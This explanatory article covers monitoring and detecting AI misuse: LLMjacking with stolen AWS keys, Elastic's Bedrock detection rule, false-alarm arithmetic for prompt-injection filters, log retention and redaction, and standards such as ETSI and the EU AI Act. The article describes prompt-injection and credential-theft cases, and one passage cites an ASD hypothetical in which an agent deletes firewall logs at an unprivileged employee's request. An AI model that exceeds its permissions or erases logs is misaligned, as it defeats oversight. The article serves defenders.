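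Staff don't register the tools they use without permission, so a company has to look for them elsewhere. Emerging Europe suggests checking outgoing network traffic, browser records, sign-in logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Expense claims are the easiest to check, but they show only the tools that staff paid for and claimed back.

The inventory also makes some alerts simple. If a cloud account has no AI projects, it should make no model calls, so even one call deserves an alert and false alarms should be rare. Better still, the company can block the calls. AWS lets customers write a policy that denies the use of models, which would have stopped a thief with an ordinary stolen key from running up a bill in such an account.

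Accounts that do use models need a spending alarm. If a company sets one at $100 a day above its normal bill, a thief would reach that limit in about 80 minutes at the average rate of Permiso's bill, or in about three minutes at Brucato's worst-case rate. If the cost data arrive only once a day, the company could lose a full day's charges before the alarm goes off. That is a thirtieth of what it would lose by waiting a month.

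The same alarm would miss lighter use, such as the traffic Sysdig saw on a typical day or the few model calls in the November 2025 break-in. To catch these, a company needs alerts based on the audit log. One useful alert is for requests for a higher quota, which AWS records there. Most companies rarely make such requests, and it should be easy to check whether a staff member made one.

An analyst searching the AWS audit log by hand can miss model calls, because AWS classes them as read-only events and a filter that shows only changes hides them. The standard event history covers only the past 90 days, and customers who want a longer record have to set one up.

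### Identities and links between records

If each agent has its own identity, a security team can define what is normal for that agent. An accounts clerk might have good reasons to email a stranger, search the shared drive or download a large file, so an alert on any of these would often be a false alarm. An AI assistant that only summarises her mail doesn't need to do any of them. But if it acts under her account, an automatic rule can't easily distinguish its actions from hers.

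ASD's ACSC advises developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates. This doesn't seem to be common practice yet. According to Emerging Europe, only 46% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported securing non-human identities in their AI workflows.

The Drift case shows the limit of this control, since Salesforce's log already attributed the thief's activity to the Drift connection. A separate identity makes misuse easier to recognise, but someone still has to write the rule to detect it.

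Comparing records can reveal an attack that no single record shows. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems, so that one system can check an agent's reports against another's logs. In the postmark-mcp case, the assistant's tool-call log would have listed one recipient for each message, while the mail service's record should have listed two. A program that compared the two nightly would have found the difference after the first day of use. It would also flag harmless copies, such as those a company automatically sends to its own archive, until somebody added the archive's address to a list of exceptions.

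The agencies also warn that tools may operate outside the part of the system that an organisation monitors, as postmark-mcp did.

### A published rule for stolen keys

Elastic, the log-search company, publishes detection rules that its customers can run on their own records. One of these rules, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, is meant to spot LLMjacking on AWS. It raises an alert when someone uses a key to list the models available on Bedrock and then successfully runs one of them with the same key within 15 minutes.

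The rule applies only to long-term keys, which belong to a named user account and work until somebody cancels them. Most legitimate software on Bedrock instead uses a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, with credentials that expire. Long-term keys are the kind that people publish on GitHub by mistake, and they still work when a thief finds them weeks later.

Finished software also rarely requests the list, because a developer normally chooses a model while building the application and writes its name into the settings. A thief with an unfamiliar key has a reason to request it, because they don't know what the key can reach. No step is suspicious on its own, but Elastic rates their combination with a long-term key as high severity.

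An engineer trying out Bedrock for the first time might well set off the same alert by using a long-term key on a laptop to list the models, pick one and send it a test question within a few minutes. Elastic advises checking whether the key belongs to a known developer and whether the request came from that person's usual address. The false alarm still has some value because it identifies an engineer who should switch to temporary credentials.

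If the owner can't explain the activity, Elastic suggests checking whether the key has leaked into published code, which program made the request, and whether the call started a burst of calls. The prompt log, if it is on, shows what the person asked. The rule needs only the audit log, so it works for the many customers who have never turned on the prompt log.

The rule runs every ten minutes. At Brucato's worst-case rate of $32 a minute, a ten-minute wait would cost $320, so what matters is how quickly a person cancels the key. In Permiso's test, an alert on the first day could have prevented almost the whole bill if the thief had listed the models before using one.

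Customers need other rules for the cases this one doesn't cover, including stolen temporary credentials and calls through Bedrock's newer endpoint. The rule also relies on AWS's audit log, so it wouldn't have helped the Microsoft customers in the Storm-2139 case.

### Two hundred false alarms a day

Detecting malicious text in prompts is much harder, because harmless prompts vary so much and attacks are so rare. Suppose a company's staff send 200,000 prompts a day, two of which contain injected instructions. A filter that catches 90% of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 200 false alarms a day and detect at most two real attacks.

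On an average day it flags 1.8 of the two malicious prompts (90% of 2). It also flags about 200 harmless ones (0.1% of 199,998). The share of alarms that are real is therefore

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 200) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. An analyst could check a hundred alarms in a row, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that the filter is broken.

A better detection rate would barely help. If the filter caught every malicious prompt, there would be 2 real alarms a day instead of 1.8, and still 200 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 111,000, about a hundredth of the assumed rate.

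The company could instead require a second signal before it calls an analyst, such as a tool-call log entry showing that the assistant contacted an outside address the user hadn't mentioned. Suppose this signal appears for 90% of the malicious prompts the filter catches, but only 1% of the harmless ones it flags. The table compares the two approaches, assuming each alarm takes ten minutes of an analyst's time at an illustrative $50 an hour.

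| | Filter alone | Filter and second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts flagged per day | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| False alarms per day | 200 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 45% |
| Checking time per day | 33.6 hours | 36 minutes |
| Cost of checking per year | About $614,000 | About $11,000 |

The second signal cuts the analysts' work by about 98%, but the company misses 19% of malicious prompts instead of 10%. That is probably a good trade, since an analyst with 200 alarms a day would start skipping some of them anyway. The extra misses would mostly be attacks in which the assistant never contacted an unexpected address, and many of those would have done no harm.

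The calculation depends on how often harmless prompts produce both signals. For example, someone on the security team might ask an assistant to analyse a suspicious email and look up the website it mentions. The prompt would contain real injected text, and the assistant would have a good reason to contact an unfamiliar address. If 10% of the filter's false alarms also show the second signal, there would be 20 false alarms a day and only about 7.5% of alarms would be real. The company would need to measure this rate on its own traffic.

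Two malicious prompts a day may also be a large overestimate. Google's scan of the web found few injections that aimed to steal data, and a typical company might receive two a year. The filter alone would then produce about 73,000 false alarms a year and 1.8 real ones. Adding the second signal would cut the false alarms to 730 a year, or two a day. Spending twenty minutes a day reviewing them is reasonable when watching for a rare but serious attack, whereas the four full-time analysts needed with the filter alone would be hard to justify.

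Links between records are also worth paying for, because the second signal works only if the software can match a prompt to the actions that followed it. Without those links, the software has to match them by time alone and will sometimes attach one employee's outside address to another employee's prompt.

Sorting agents by risk would also reduce the work. Help Net Security reports that Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends stronger checks for agents that can reach sensitive data and occasional sampling for the rest. If only a tenth of the 200,000 prompts go to assistants that can send messages or open private files, checking just those would cut the filter's false alarms to 20 a day, even without a second signal.

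### How to keep the logs from becoming a liability

An organisation has to protect its prompt logs as carefully as the systems it monitors. Redaction, restricted access and short retention reduce the harm from a leak, but each also limits what investigators can see.

Redaction means removing sensitive details before storing the text. Software can recognise a card number or an access key fairly reliably because these have a fixed format, but it is much worse at recognising a confidential plan described in ordinary sentences. Redaction can also remove evidence. If it deletes every email address from the clerk's log, an investigator will see that the hidden instructions told the assistant to send files somewhere, but not where.

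One solution is to replace each address with its own fixed code. An investigator can then see that 40 employees received mail from the same stranger, and can request the real address from whoever holds the key to the codes. The records may still count as personal data. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* notes that organisations may have data protection obligations for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. A company should also run its detection software on the text before redacting it, because redaction may remove the suspicious part.

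Access restrictions have to cover changing the logs as well as reading them. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. An employee without special privileges asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The employee couldn't have deleted the logs directly. Keeping a copy of the logs in a separate account, which neither the agents nor their administrators can change, would protect against such requests and against intruders who gain administrator rights.

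A company could let analysts read only the alerts and the tool-call log at first, require a second person's approval to open the full conversation, and record who opened what. This would address some of the staff's privacy concerns, but finding the second person would delay an urgent investigation.

Short retention limits how much a thief can steal at once, but how short it can be depends on how long attacks take to discover. Mandiant's median time to discovery is 14 days, so keeping 30 days of text would cover at least half of similar cases. For espionage its median is 122 days, so the text from the early weeks of most attacks would already have been deleted. A sensible compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after a month or two, keep the less revealing tool-call and audit logs for a year, and save any conversation that an alert has flagged until somebody has investigated it.

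### What standards and official guidance ask for

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. The standard applies to developers and to "system operators", which include any business that deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

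The ETSI standard requires operators to log system and user actions ("shall"), to support compliance, investigations and repairs, but only recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches ("should"). An organisation could therefore meet the standard without anyone reading its logs. Those logs would help it work out the extent of an attack but not stop one.

Other parts of the standard support monitoring indirectly. Operators have to keep a full inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, and have a plan for handling incidents. They also have to tell users how the system will use and store their data, including whether employees will review it, so a company that logs its staff's prompts would have to tell its staff. ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control when deciding how to deal with a risk. It doesn't specify how long to keep logs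 or whether to include the text of prompts.

The standard is based on the UK's code of practice, which is also voluntary. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the code's twelfth principle is that operators should log system and user actions, and that operators and developers should analyse the logs to check that the system behaves as expected. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to do this, but organisations may choose other solutions.

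The guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners is much more detailed. The six agencies published it on 1 May 2026, according to the US cyber security agency CISA (2026). They want organisations to monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, log every change in an agent's privileges, and record which tools it used and what information it retrieved. They also recommend automatic responses, such as cutting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

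The agencies acknowledge that agents produce very large logs, that much of the content is repetitive, and that useful signals are hard to extract. The agencies recommend logging methods that save storage without losing critical information, but they don't say which information is critical. A small company could easily read the recommendations and not know where to start.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up in July with a shorter list that may be more useful to such a company. It includes live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and their outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. None of this advice is legally binding.

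### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant, sales chatbot or programming tool usually wouldn't be in these categories, so the logging rules probably wouldn't have applied to most of the products in the known attacks.

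The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it could present a risk. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems' logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

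For all other high-risk systems, the Act leaves open what the logs must contain. It doesn't mention prompts or tool calls. A provider might decide that these are relevant events for a system built on a language model, but the article doesn't clearly require logging them.

The research paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. This gap matters more for ordinary mistakes than for attacks, but a record of who approved an agent's action would also help someone investigating an attack.

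Article 19 covers how long providers, the companies that supply the systems, must keep the logs. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives the minimum as six months, although it lists the duty under Article 12. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to monitor the system's operation and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. This applies only to logs under the deployer's control, so a deployer has none to keep if the provider holds the only copy.

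Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can override the six-month minimum. A company that wants to delete prompts after 30 days because that seems safer would therefore need to check whether data protection law requires or allows it. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. The rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that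 companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready.

### How well does any of this work?

Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that organisations with these controls suffer fewer or smaller AI incidents. Sanmi Koyejo leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, which gave input to the AIUC-1 Consortium's briefing on AI security risks. He acknowledged to Help Net Security that there are no large, long-term studies yet comparing organisations that use technically specific security frameworks with those that rely on broader governance. He said the field is "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison".

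Koyejo still expects specific controls to work better than general policies. He argues by analogy with multifactor authentication, which reduced break-ins in ways that policy commitments had not. The analogy is reasonable for access controls but weaker for monitoring, because a second sign-in step works automatically, while somebody has to read a log. He also has an interest in the answer because he co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on structured AI security controls. The benefits he reports among early adopters are faster purchasing and easier audits, neither of which measures security.

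Wang makes a similar argument about credentials. She says that in cloud security, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials limited how far intruders could spread. She also points out that an agent can't use access nobody gave it. Her argument is logically convincing, but it supports access control more than monitoring.

IBM's 2026 study includes relevant cost figures, though they cover breaches of every kind. According to Emerging Europe, breaches cost about $226,000 less, or 4.5% of the $4.99 million average, at organisations that used identity and access management. They cost about $201,000 more at organisations with poor visibility of which applications they had and where. IBM examined each factor separately, so the amounts can't be added together, and neither amount shows that the factor caused the difference.

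In the same study, breaches at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work cost an average of $4 million and took 215 days to identify and contain, compared with $5.93 million and 280 days at organisations that used none. Automatic detection may well have helped, since software can check records much faster than people can. But a company that can afford extensive automation probably also has more skilled staff and better-maintained systems, and IBM didn't adjust for this.
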